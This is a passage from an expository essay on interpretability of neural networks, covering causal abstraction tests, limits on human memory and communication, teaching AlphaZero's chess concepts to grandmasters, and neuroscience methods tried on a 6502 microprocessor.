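To test this, an experimenter first runs the network on 4, 5 and 6 and records the activations of that group, which should represent 4 + 5 = 9. She then runs it on 1, 2 and 3, where its normal answer is 6. Partway through, she replaces the group's activations with the recorded ones. If the hypothesis is right, the network will add the inserted 9 to the 3 and answer 12.

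Other hypotheses predict different answers. The network will answer 9 (4 + 2 + 3) if the group holds only the first digit, 15 if it holds the total of all three, and still 6 if the network doesn't use the group at all. The 1,000 possible inputs form a million ordered pairs, so a computer can try every swap. If every answer is as predicted, and the network also passes the same test for the place where it keeps the third digit, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network on these inputs.

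Researchers call each swap an interchange intervention, and the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. If 970,000 of the million swaps produce the predicted answer, the accuracy is 97 percent.

A network can get every question right and still fail some of the swaps, because it computes its answers somewhat differently from the proposed algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network with two true-or-false inputs that answers correctly in all four cases. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, with 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each, which makes 32 possible swaps. The network's answer differs from the algorithm's in six of them, so it scores 26 out of 32, or 81.25 percent.

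The score can also be too high. If a task has only two possible answers, guessing gets about half the swaps right. Some swaps test nothing, such as replacing the sum of 4 and 5 with the sum of 3 and 6, because both equal 9. Geiger and colleagues therefore paid special attention to swaps that should change the answer.

### Trained networks

Geiger and colleagues then tried the method on BERT, a language model from Google that they trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences were artificial and full of words like "every", "no" and "not". One example is "every silly professor sells not every book". BERT was right on 88 percent of new examples, compared with only 46 percent for an older kind of network. The proposed algorithm compares the sentences phrase by phrase and combines the results.

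They took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly and tried all one million swaps for each phrase and each likely location. Then they looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap worked in both directions. For almost every phrase in BERT, this set included a substantial share of the 1,000 examples. The sets were much smaller for the weaker network.

They also compared their method with probes, small programs trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. Using probes, they could detect the relation between two noun phrases nearly everywhere they tested, but the swaps showed that BERT used it in only a few places.

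Geiger and colleagues cite Lillicrap and Kording for the worry that high-level causal explanations of complex networks are an unrealistic goal, and they offered this study as an answer. The study shows that such explanations can be partly right about a trained network. But the algorithm fits only some of the examples, and the sentences came from the same rules as the algorithm. The result also doesn't meet the standard Lillicrap and Kording set, because nobody could use it to write a network that handles ordinary English.

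With large language models, researchers usually have to settle for an approximate match, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes. One reason is that a network may use different procedures for different inputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, as it added three numbers from 1 to 10. The paper tested five descriptions of which numbers the model had already added at each layer: none, one of the three possible pairs, or all three. It proposes combining several simple algorithms, each used for the inputs it fits. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses the same score to study how Llama, a language model from Meta, reasons about things that repeat in a cycle.

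Another difficulty is that trained networks seldom keep one variable in its own group of neurons. Suppose two neurons have activations p and q, and the network stores one quantity as p + q and another as p − q. Changing either activation alone would alter both quantities. If p is 3 and q is 1, and the experimenter wants to replace only the sum with its value from a different run, 10, they can set p to 6 and q to 4, which leaves the difference at 2. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a way to search for such combinations automatically by rotating the axes along which researchers measure the activations.

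Psychologists use a matching task to test abstract thought in infants and apes. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither, so a pair of circles and a pair of squares count as alike, as do two mismatched pairs. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, researchers could not match the obvious algorithm for this task to groups of neurons in a trained network until they allowed rotations.

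### Maps that do all the work

Allowing rotations raises the question of whether to allow more complicated maps too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the same task. Their proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, including that no two inputs produce exactly the same activations in any layer and that activations in every layer can produce every possible output.

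This happens because no two inputs are assumed to produce the same activations, so the activations identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, compute what the chosen algorithm would do after a swap, and select activations that make the network give that answer. Similarly, someone who has seen a shopping list can write a codebook that decodes it as *Hamlet*, but only by putting the play in the codebook.

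Sutter and colleagues also showed that computers can learn such maps in practice. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should continue with "Juana". With a complicated enough map, the proposed algorithm got a perfect score on language models that still had random weights and could not do the task.

The most common reply is to allow only simple maps. When Sutter and colleagues used linear maps, which include rotations, they came close to a perfect score only for the fully trained model, and the score roughly followed the model's ability during training. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that nobody had yet found a variable in a large pretrained language model that required a nonlinear map, though researchers had found some in small networks. Cao and Yamins similarly allowed only the kinds of mixture that link one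 monkey's neurons to another's.

Favouring linear maps is sensible but hard to justify from first principles. Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined to do so but cannot formalise the intuition. Even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task. One could instead count a map's length as part of the description, so that long maps lose their advantage. Researchers have proposed this and other remedies for probes, but have not agreed on one.

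People can also test a map on inputs that weren't used to make it. Sutter and colleagues' complicated map failed on sentences with new names. They compare their theorem to extreme overfitting, in which a map fits particular examples rather than a general pattern. Being able to run this test is a strong point in favour of causal abstraction, because an explanation that predicts new cases is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the map. But some of their maps did work on new data in other experiments, so the test will not catch every bad explanation.

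### Several explanations that pass the same test

Even simple maps can leave researchers with too many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. These procedures always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ.

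The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so Méloux and colleagues could search it exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. Both passed the swap test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the neurons.

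Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. No network had just one interpretation, and choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow them to one either.

Some of these explanations may have passed because the tests were too weak. A circuit passed if it worked when researchers removed the rest of the network, whether or not the removed parts normally affected the answer. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for the whole network and give a causal reason for leaving anything out. They also found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several tasks at once, up to about four. Large language models learn a vast number of tasks, so they may have fewer competing explanations, but nobody has shown this.

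Another reply is that people don't need a unique explanation. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities and make identical predictions. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that researchers should stop looking for one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study the same animal as a set of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know.

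This is a good defence of using several levels of description, as Marr did. It is less convincing for the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. If one person says that the network checks whether both inputs are true and another says that it never does, an engineer who wants to alter that step needs to know who is right. She can use either explanation if both predict the same results for every change she might make.

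In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that each network does have a unique underlying explanation in its learned structure. They judge any other explanation by how closely its steps match the network's activations at each layer, as well as by whether it gives the right output. This test would exclude many of the rival accounts of XOR. But the more closely an explanation has to follow the activations, the less it can leave out, and it may become as hard to use as an exact explanation.

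### Whether different learners find the same abstractions

Rival descriptions would be less of a worry if almost any capable learner would find the same few. In 2021 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out a version of this idea that he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. He claims that most of the detail in an object makes no difference to things far away from it, so a short summary captures nearly all of its distant effects. For example, a driver needs to know where a tree is and how thick its trunk is, but not how its cells are arranged. He also claims that these summaries are the concepts people use every day, and that a wide variety of other learners will come to use approximately the same ones.

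If all this is true, a trained network will contain something close to people's concept of a tree, and researchers can hope to find it with a simple map. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a related reason for hope, which is that training data inherits regularities from the world, and a network can handle new cases only if it learns some of them. Networks trained on randomised data can memorise it, but have no regularities to apply to new cases.

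Different people sometimes classify things in nearly the same way. In the 1920s the biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished 137 species of bird in a mountainous part of New Guinea. The people who lived there had 136 names for them, using one name for two very similar species. But Mayr and the New Guineans had the same kind of eyes and brain, so their agreement is little evidence of how other kinds of learners would classify things.

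Artificial networks are a better test. Image-recognising networks that start from different random weights regularly learn to detect edges in their early layers, as cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys do. The match between photograph-sorting networks and a monkey's visual system also fits the hypothesis. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT compared networks trained on images with language models. They checked whether the pictures that an image network represented most similarly had captions that a language model also represented as similar. The agreement was closer for more capable language models. Huh and colleagues proposed that all such networks are converging on a shared model of reality.

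But the agreement was low, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the researchers did not settle how much of the gap was noise. Networks may also agree because people build them in similar ways and train them on similar data. In another study from 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 that started from different random weights. Only 1 to 5 percent of the neurons had a counterpart in the other copies that responded to the same inputs. This figure may understate the agreement, since the copies could hold the same features in different mixtures of neurons.

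The best evidence against the claim about human concepts is a 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. They altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network classify a dog, for example, as a cat. They then gave each altered photograph the network's wrong label and trained a new network only on these photographs, so the training set looked mislabelled to a person. Yet the new network did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The alterations must have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs but that people don't use.

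Different networks often make the same mistakes on such altered photographs, so they may converge on abstractions that people do not share. Wentworth's mathematical arguments do not yet rule this out. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed them in 2023 and concluded that his theorems did not support several of the main claims. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat it as a separate conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and think that attempts to explain networks by their mechanisms can succeed only if it is true.

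## Experiments on how much people can grasp and pass on

Whether people can understand the algorithms networks learn, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture, depends partly on what people are capable of. Psychologists have measured for decades how much a person can keep in mind at once and how quickly people can convey information to one another. More recently, researchers have tried to teach people what a network has learned and tested whether the teaching worked.

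### Four items and four variables

In 1997 Steven Luck and Edward Vogel showed people a set of coloured squares for a fraction of a second. About a second later they showed the set again, sometimes with one colour changed, and asked whether anything was different. People almost never made mistakes with up to three squares, but made more and more as the number rose from four to twelve.

The psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed many experiments in 2001 and concluded that people can hold about four items in mind if they have no chance to rehearse or group them. He estimates the limit with a simple formula. Suppose a person remembers K of N squares, and the experimenter asks whether one particular square has changed. She knows the answer if it is one of the K squares, and otherwise she guesses. Write H for the share of changed squares that she reports as changed, and F for the share of unchanged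 squares that she mistakenly reports as changed. Guessing adds the same amount to both, so it cancels out:

K = N × (H − F)

With eight squares, someone who reports 75 percent of the changes and wrongly reports a change 25 percent of the time when nothing has changed has a limit of 8 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 4 squares. Cowan's later review, *The Magical Mystery Four*, puts the limit at three to five meaningful items for young adults. An item can be anything the person already knows as a unit, so "FBI" may count as one item rather than three.

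To use an explanation, people also have to work out how its parts affect one another. Graeme Halford and colleagues tested this ability in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) with graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. For example, fertiliser might help tomatoes more in sunny beds than in shady ones, which involves two variables. If that difference were larger in dry soil than in wet soil, the interaction would involve three. Five variables with two settings each produce 32 combinations to compare.

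*How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) describes an experiment in which 30 academics looked at graphs of made-up variables, a kind of data they were used to interpreting, and completed sentences describing the interactions. They were significantly slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. "I kept losing information," one participant said. Halford and colleagues concluded that four variables are about the limit.

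Some designers have built this limit into their software. *An alternative to the black box* describes a decision tree for scheduling jobs, and its designers allowed at most three variables after the first because of the research on four variables. This may be stricter than necessary. Halford and colleagues chose problems that people could not break into smaller steps, whereas someone using a decision tree can answer one question, forget it and go on to the next. The limit is more relevant to someone who wants to know how the whole tree behaves.

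People may not notice when they reach the limit. According to the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of a task and make the wrong decision. The simplified version is, in effect, an abstraction that nobody has checked.

### Rules that are hard to learn

In 2000 the psychologist Jacob Feldman tested whether the length of a rule predicts how hard it is to learn. He showed people examples of a category and asked them which objects belonged to it. His experiments covered 41 logically distinct types of category, far more than earlier researchers had tried. For each type, he found the shortest formula that defines it using only "and", "or" and "not", and measured the formula's length by counting every mention of a property.

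Suppose the objects are large or small, black or white, and triangular or square. A category's length is the number of times its shortest formula mentions a property. "Black" has a length of 1, and "black triangles and white squares" has a length of 4. The category of objects that have an odd number of the properties black, triangular and large has a length of 10. Feldman found that people had more trouble with categories that had longer formulas, and proposed that difficulty is proportional to length.

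Feldman's measure works like Kolmogorov complexity in a very restricted language, so its values depend on which language is chosen. If the language also had a word for "exactly one of the two", the formula for black triangles and white squares would shrink from length 4 to length 2, and the one for odd numbers of properties from 10 to 3. In 2006 Ronaldo Vigo showed that Feldman had missed shorter formulas for some of his categories. The experiments therefore support a link between formula length and difficulty, but they don't establish an exact law.

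Feldman's participants also had to discover each rule from examples. Someone who is told to count an object's properties and say yes if the number is odd can apply that rule at once. So a theory that is very hard to discover may still be easy to pass on.

### Overrating one's own understanding

People are poor judges of whether they understand how something works. In the first of a series of experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported in 2002, 16 graduate students at Yale rated how well they understood devices such as zippers, flush toilets and sewing machines. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of some of the devices and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell because they had discovered, in trying to explain the devices, how much they didn't know.

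Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They found that people were much less overconfident about facts such as capital cities, about the plots of films, and about procedures such as baking cookies. One explanation they gave is that people can see many of a device's parts and mistake what they can see for what they know.

This makes a person's feeling that she understands a network weak evidence that she does. Asking her to explain the network is a better test, and Queloz and Beckmann consider such requests central to how people decide whom to trust. Asking her to predict what the network will do is an even better test.

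### How fast people can pass things on

People speak some languages much faster than others, but each syllable carries less information in the fast languages. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) compared 17 languages in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* and found that these two differences nearly cancel, so that speech conveys about 39 bits a second on average. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* gives the range as 5 to 8 bits per syllable, where 5 bits is enough to pick out one syllable from 32. Conveying 39 bits a second therefore takes nearly eight syllables a second at the low end of that range and just under five at the high end.

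Signers produce about two signs a second. *Professional or Amateur?* notes that signed and spoken languages appear to convey meaning at similar rates, as one would expect given that interpreters can translate between them live.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated an even lower rate of about 10 bits a second for human behaviour in general. Their main example is a fast typist, who produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second.

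"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" reports similar rates in tasks that do not depend on fast fingers. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so memorising one means taking in 65 bits. A record holder who solves cubes blindfolded memorised one in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second. The order of a shuffled pack of cards contains about 226 bits, and a champion memorised one in 12.74 seconds, or 18 bits a second. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, so nearly all of that information has no effect on what the person does.

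In 2025 the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argued that Zheng and Meister's figure leaves out most of what the nervous system does, such as the constant corrections that keep a walking person upright. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure counts only differences that change the outcome of a task, such as which key a person presses, and not how hard they press it. The figure is also approximate, as Zheng and Meister list rates from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to as much as 50 for recognising objects. The New York Times (2024) reported that people type 51 words a minute on average, which would be about 4 bits a second.

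The two estimates also measure language differently. Coupé and colleagues measured how predictable each syllable is from the one before it. A listener who follows the whole conversation can predict much more, and taking this into account, Zheng and Meister estimate 13 bits a second for listening to English. Both figures are reasonable, but the higher one, from Coupé and colleagues, includes much that the listener could have guessed.

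Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection is serious for measuring how much the brain does. It matters less for communicating theories, because people can't pass on the signals that keep them balanced. Knowledge that people pick up without noticing is a harder case. Zheng and Meister reply with the example of kittens raised surrounded by vertical stripes. The stripes changed the wiring of the kittens' brains, but the kittens had learned only that edges lie within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, which is about 2 bits. This is a fair point about simple image statistics, but it does not show that people learn equally little from years of looking at faces.

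At 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day, a person would take in about 525 megabytes by the age of 20. Lillicrap and Kording think people know a megabyte or more about their language, and at this rate a person could take in one megabyte in two weeks. But 525 megabytes is less than a sixth of the 3.5 gigabytes in even a very small language model.

A one-terabyte file contains 8 trillion bits, so reading it aloud at 39 bits a second would take about 6,500 years. A file of random digits would take even longer, because each digit carries about 3.3 bits and the speaker would have to say nearly 12 of them every second to keep up that rate.

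### Ways around the limits

The calculation shows that nobody can pass on a terabyte bit by bit, but people might still be able to pass on what matters in it, or use the rest with help. People have several ways to use far more information than they can hold in mind.

One way to remember more is to group small items into larger ones, which psychologists call chunking. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and colleagues described a student who could at first repeat about seven digits. After more than 230 hours of practice, he could repeat 79. He was a runner and had learned to turn groups of digits into running times. But when the researchers gave him letters, he could still repeat only about six.

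Chess players also group what they see into chunks. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds. A master could put many more pieces back in the right places than a beginner, but lost nearly all of this advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Chunking therefore works only if the material contains patterns that the person has already learned. People who study a network may need years of practice before they can see its activations in chunks, and they may never manage it if the network's patterns are unlike anything people know.

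Writing removes much of the burden on memory. A person with a pencil can multiply two ten-digit numbers while keeping only a few digits in mind at a time. But she still has to read what is on the page, so paper does little about the limit on reading that Suzuki and Wang also mention.

Diagrams can let people take in a relation between many numbers at a glance. *Flexibility in data interpretation* describes a curve that shows acceleration by how sharply it bends, so the reader doesn't have to compare the points one by one. *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs* notes that people often behave very differently with the same information in two kinds of graph. The limit Halford and colleagues found may therefore depend partly on how they drew the interactions.

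Computers let people skip most of the detail. A biologist interested in one of the fly's 139,000 neurons can have a computer list that neuron's strongest inputs. But she needs some idea of how the brain works to know which neuron to ask about, and she has to get that from a description short enough to understand.

Ordinary language may help people work around a limit on how much of the past they can use to predict what comes next. In *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, Futrell and Hahn (2025) simulated codes and found that those requiring the least information about the past broke messages into nearly independent parts, much like words and phrases. If this is why languages have words, people should find it easiest to describe systems that also divide into nearly independent parts.

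### Teaching chess grandmasters what a network knows

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became better at chess than any person by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and judges positions, with a search through possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many of the network's internal representations correspond to concepts that people use, though it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have, then tried to teach them to people.

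They represented a concept as a list of weights on the network's neurons. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a given position with weaker lines it had rejected. They scored each line by the weighted sum of its activations, and looked for weights that gave the preferred line at least as high a score as the others at every step. Suppose two neurons have activations of 5 and 2 in the preferred line and 1 and 2 in a rejected one. A weight of 1 on the first neuron and 0 on the second gives scores of 5 and 1, so the first neuron may be part of the reason for AlphaZero's choice. They preferred solutions with small total weight, so that each concept would involve few neurons.

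They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This made the concepts more likely to be ones AlphaZero had learned late in training, after mastering the basics.

Next, they checked whether a concept could be taught to another program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This check eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts.

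Finally, they compared AlphaZero's own games with those of grandmasters, using 17,184 positions from each set. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's activations on AlphaZero's games than from those on the human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original ones.

The pupils were four of the world's strongest players. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to find the best move in four positions per concept, then studied those positions with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried four new positions per concept. Nobody described the concepts to them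 or told them which positions belonged together.

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which tempted the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed the opponent's king just enough for AlphaZero to give up its queen later and still have the advantage. The grandmaster solved none of the four positions for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

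All four players solved more positions after the lesson. Out of 12 positions, three of them went from 0 to 5 correct, from 4 to 7 and from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25 percent of the positions before the lesson and 47 percent afterwards. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right. The average gain was 0.85 positions per concept, and their standard error of 0.12 would make that gain very unlikely to be chance. But with 8 rises, 2 falls and a total gain of 11 positions, the usual standard error across 13 concepts can't be below about 0.32. If each of the ten concepts that changed had been equally likely to go up or down, at least eight would have gone up about 5 percent of the time. The gain may still be real, but the evidence for it is weaker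 than the published standard error suggests.

The experiment also had no control group, so the players may have learned that these puzzles tend to have strange answers, without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it would affect top players less because they routinely look for surprising moves. To test whether the concepts added anything, a second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions from its games, the comparison that the researchers made for the student program.

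The scoring may have underestimated the players, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and players sometimes mentioned that move in their comments but chose another. The teaching did not always work, however. One concept involved gaining space instead of winning back a lost pawn. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one such position before the lesson. Afterwards, in a new position, the grandmaster considered the right move but rejected it.

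The experiment by Schut and colleagues suggests that strong players can learn something from a network's internal patterns, which is evidence against the claim that such knowledge is always beyond people. But it did not produce a theory that people could communicate to one another. The researchers described some of the concepts in writing but admitted that the descriptions might not capture their depth, and nobody tested whether the grandmasters could teach another player what they had learned. The researchers also chose concepts that were easy to teach to a program, so the result is little evidence about whether people could learn the ones they discarded.

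Go players provide evidence from a much larger group, though not from an experiment. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat a leading player in 2016. Professionals also began to play more moves that nobody had tried before, and these tended to be better than earlier novelties. People can evidently learn from a system that nobody can fully explain, though many did so by studying its moves rather than its weights.

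### Whether explanations help people predict a model

People who have to decide whether to trust a model need to know what it will do and when it will be wrong. They can have one of these abilities without the other, as Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in 2021. The researchers asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. The formula used either two or eight variables, such as the number of bathrooms, and participants saw either how it weighted each variable or only its answer.

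People were best at predicting the formula's answers when it had two variables and they could see the weights. But people who could see the weights were worse at noticing when the formma made a large mistake about an unusual apartment. The researchers suggested that the extra information had overloaded them. So even a short, completely faithful explanation can distract people from checking whether the answer makes sense.

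Language models usually explain their answers in words, and several studies from 2025 suggest that these explanations persuade people more than they help them. Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with the help of a language model. People relied more on the model's answers when it gave supporting details, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contained a contradiction. Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. People judged the answers more accurately when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence.

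Marvin Limpijankit and colleagues tested directly whether a model's explanation of one answer helps people predict its answers to related questions. The explanations helped when the model was summarising news, but much less reliably when it was giving medical advice. Summarising is a skill that a model can apply in much the same way to each article, whereas medical answers depend on many separate facts. The result fits Lillicrap and Kording's view that people will find knowledge of separate facts hardest to compress.

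Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but reading it may not show people how the model reached the answer. Mosh Levy and colleagues tested whether people could pick out which earlier step in such a text had influenced a later one. The researchers had identified the influential steps by changing earlier steps and checking whether the later one changed. Participants were right 29 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 25 percent. On the questions where participants mostly agreed, the majority was right only 42 percent of the time.

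These results leave open whether people can understand language models, because the participants had little practice and the models' explanations may have been wrong or incomplete. If someone reads a model's explanation and still fails to predict the model's behavior, either the explanation or the reader could be at fault. To find out which, researchers need a system whose correct explanation they already know.

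## Attempts to explain small systems whose every part is known

Engineers designed computer chips, so people know the correct explanation of how a chip works. If neuroscientists' methods can explain brains, they should recover at least some of that explanation when applied to a chip. A simulation can also show the state of every part of a chip at every moment, so missing data cannot be the reason a researcher fails to explain it. Researchers can inspect small trained networks just as completely, but nobody starts out knowing the correct explanation of how they work.

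### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) is a study of the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Another team had removed the chip's casing with hot acid, photographed the silicon, and worked out the connections among its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. The team used this wiring diagram to build a simulation accurate enough to run video games.

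The chip repeats one cycle. It fetches an instruction from memory, such as one to add the numbers in two registers (small stores that hold one number each). A decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch on other parts of the chip, and an arithmetic unit does the addition. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of simple logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see how much of this design they could recover with standard neuroscience methods.

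Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's equivalent of the tasks an animal does in an experiment. Their simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they ran only the first ten seconds of each.

The researchers first used an algorithm to sort the chip's transistors into types by their connections, as neuroscientists do with neurons. The transistors in some groups shared a job, such as reversing a signal. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups revealed little about how the chip computes.

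Next they disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 186 were each needed for only one game. Each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as adding two digits, and a game fails if it needs that operation while starting up. No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, although a researcher who found a neuron that an animal needed for only one behaviour might conclude that the neuron was specific to that behaviour.

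*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a 2014 essay, had already illustrated this mistake with a fictional neuropsychologist. She collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer and finds that those with no picture all have damaged video cards. She correctly concludes that a computer needs its video card to show a picture, but she still doesn't know how the card produces one.

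Jonas and Kording also treated each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike, and compared the spikes with the brightness of the last pixel the game had drawn. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness. If these had been neurons in the visual system, many researchers would have concluded that they represented brightness. But Jonas and Kording knew that the transistors they examined had no direct connection with brightness.

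"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" averaged the activity in each region of the chip and found rhythms much like brain waves, but these were only by-products of the computation. It also recorded 64 transistors together and found that most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet the whole group was far from independent, as with groups of neurons.

Another method, Granger causality, tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. More data may not fix such errors. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, point out that even with perfect measurements, the stronger Granger influence can run opposite to the direction the message travels.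 They propose instead following information about one particular message through the system.

Finally, Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns. One pattern closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These were real discoveries about the chip, but nobody could use them to work out how it adds two numbers.

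### Searching for an adder

An obvious objection is that Jonas and Kording applied these methods without any hypothesis about what the parts were for. An engineer would expect a chip to contain an adder and would look for a group of transistors with the right inputs and outputs. She could also disable transistors while the chip repeated a single addition, instead of running a video game in which nearly everything runs at once. Any failure would then be related to adding.

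Jonas and Kording largely agree. They write that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had them, and that they would have learned more by controlling exactly which instructions it ran. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas concluded that neuroscientists should not collect large datasets without theories they can test.

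This counts against the hope that a theory will emerge once researchers have recorded enough detail. But the detail was necessary, because nobody could have simulated the chip or looked for an adder in it without the wiring diagram.

Other neuroscientists thought the comparison was unfair. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute told Science News that it was "provocative, but misleading". Brains have many backup circuits and change whenever an animal learns something. In a brain, he said, the software is the hardware, whereas a chip can run any number of programs on the same hardware.

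A neuroscientist's blog post, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, develops this objection. Engineers deliberately kept the levels of a computer separate so that game programmers need not think about transistors. We should therefore not expect a single transistor to have much to do with what happens on the screen. In a brain or a neural network, by contrast, learning makes gradual changes that depend on how the whole system performs, which ties the parts more closely to the outside world. Researchers have in fact found neurons that respond to particular faces, and they can steer language models by changing a few internal quantities.

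This is a good reason to expect the methods to work better on brains than on the chip, but researchers can't use it to decide which of their results to believe. The chip's rhythms and brightness-sensitive transistors looked just like findings about brains, and Jonas and Kording could dismiss them only because they already knew the chip's design.

Disabling single parts can mislead even in a system that learned its task. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a very small network to play Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. Removing one of its neurons, neuron 0, hardly changed the score. But removing only the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than removing any other single part.

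Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed many combinations of parts and gave each part a Shapley value, which is its average contribution across all the groups it could join. In the kind of case McKiernan warned about, a network might score 100 with neuron A, B or both, and 0 with neither. A adds 100 points to an empty group and nothing to a group that already contains B, so its Shapley value is 50, and so is B's. In the network they studied, neuron 0 was the most important neuron by this measure. A Shapley value measures only how much a part matters, so they had to study the network's mechanism separately to find out what neuron 0 did. They traced the critical contributions to connections through which two neurons inhibited themselves and each other.

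### A network that adds on a clock face

Researchers had more success with a network that does a single piece of arithmetic. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues explained a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, that they had trained to do modular addition. The network adds numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. People do the same with 12 when they tell time, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

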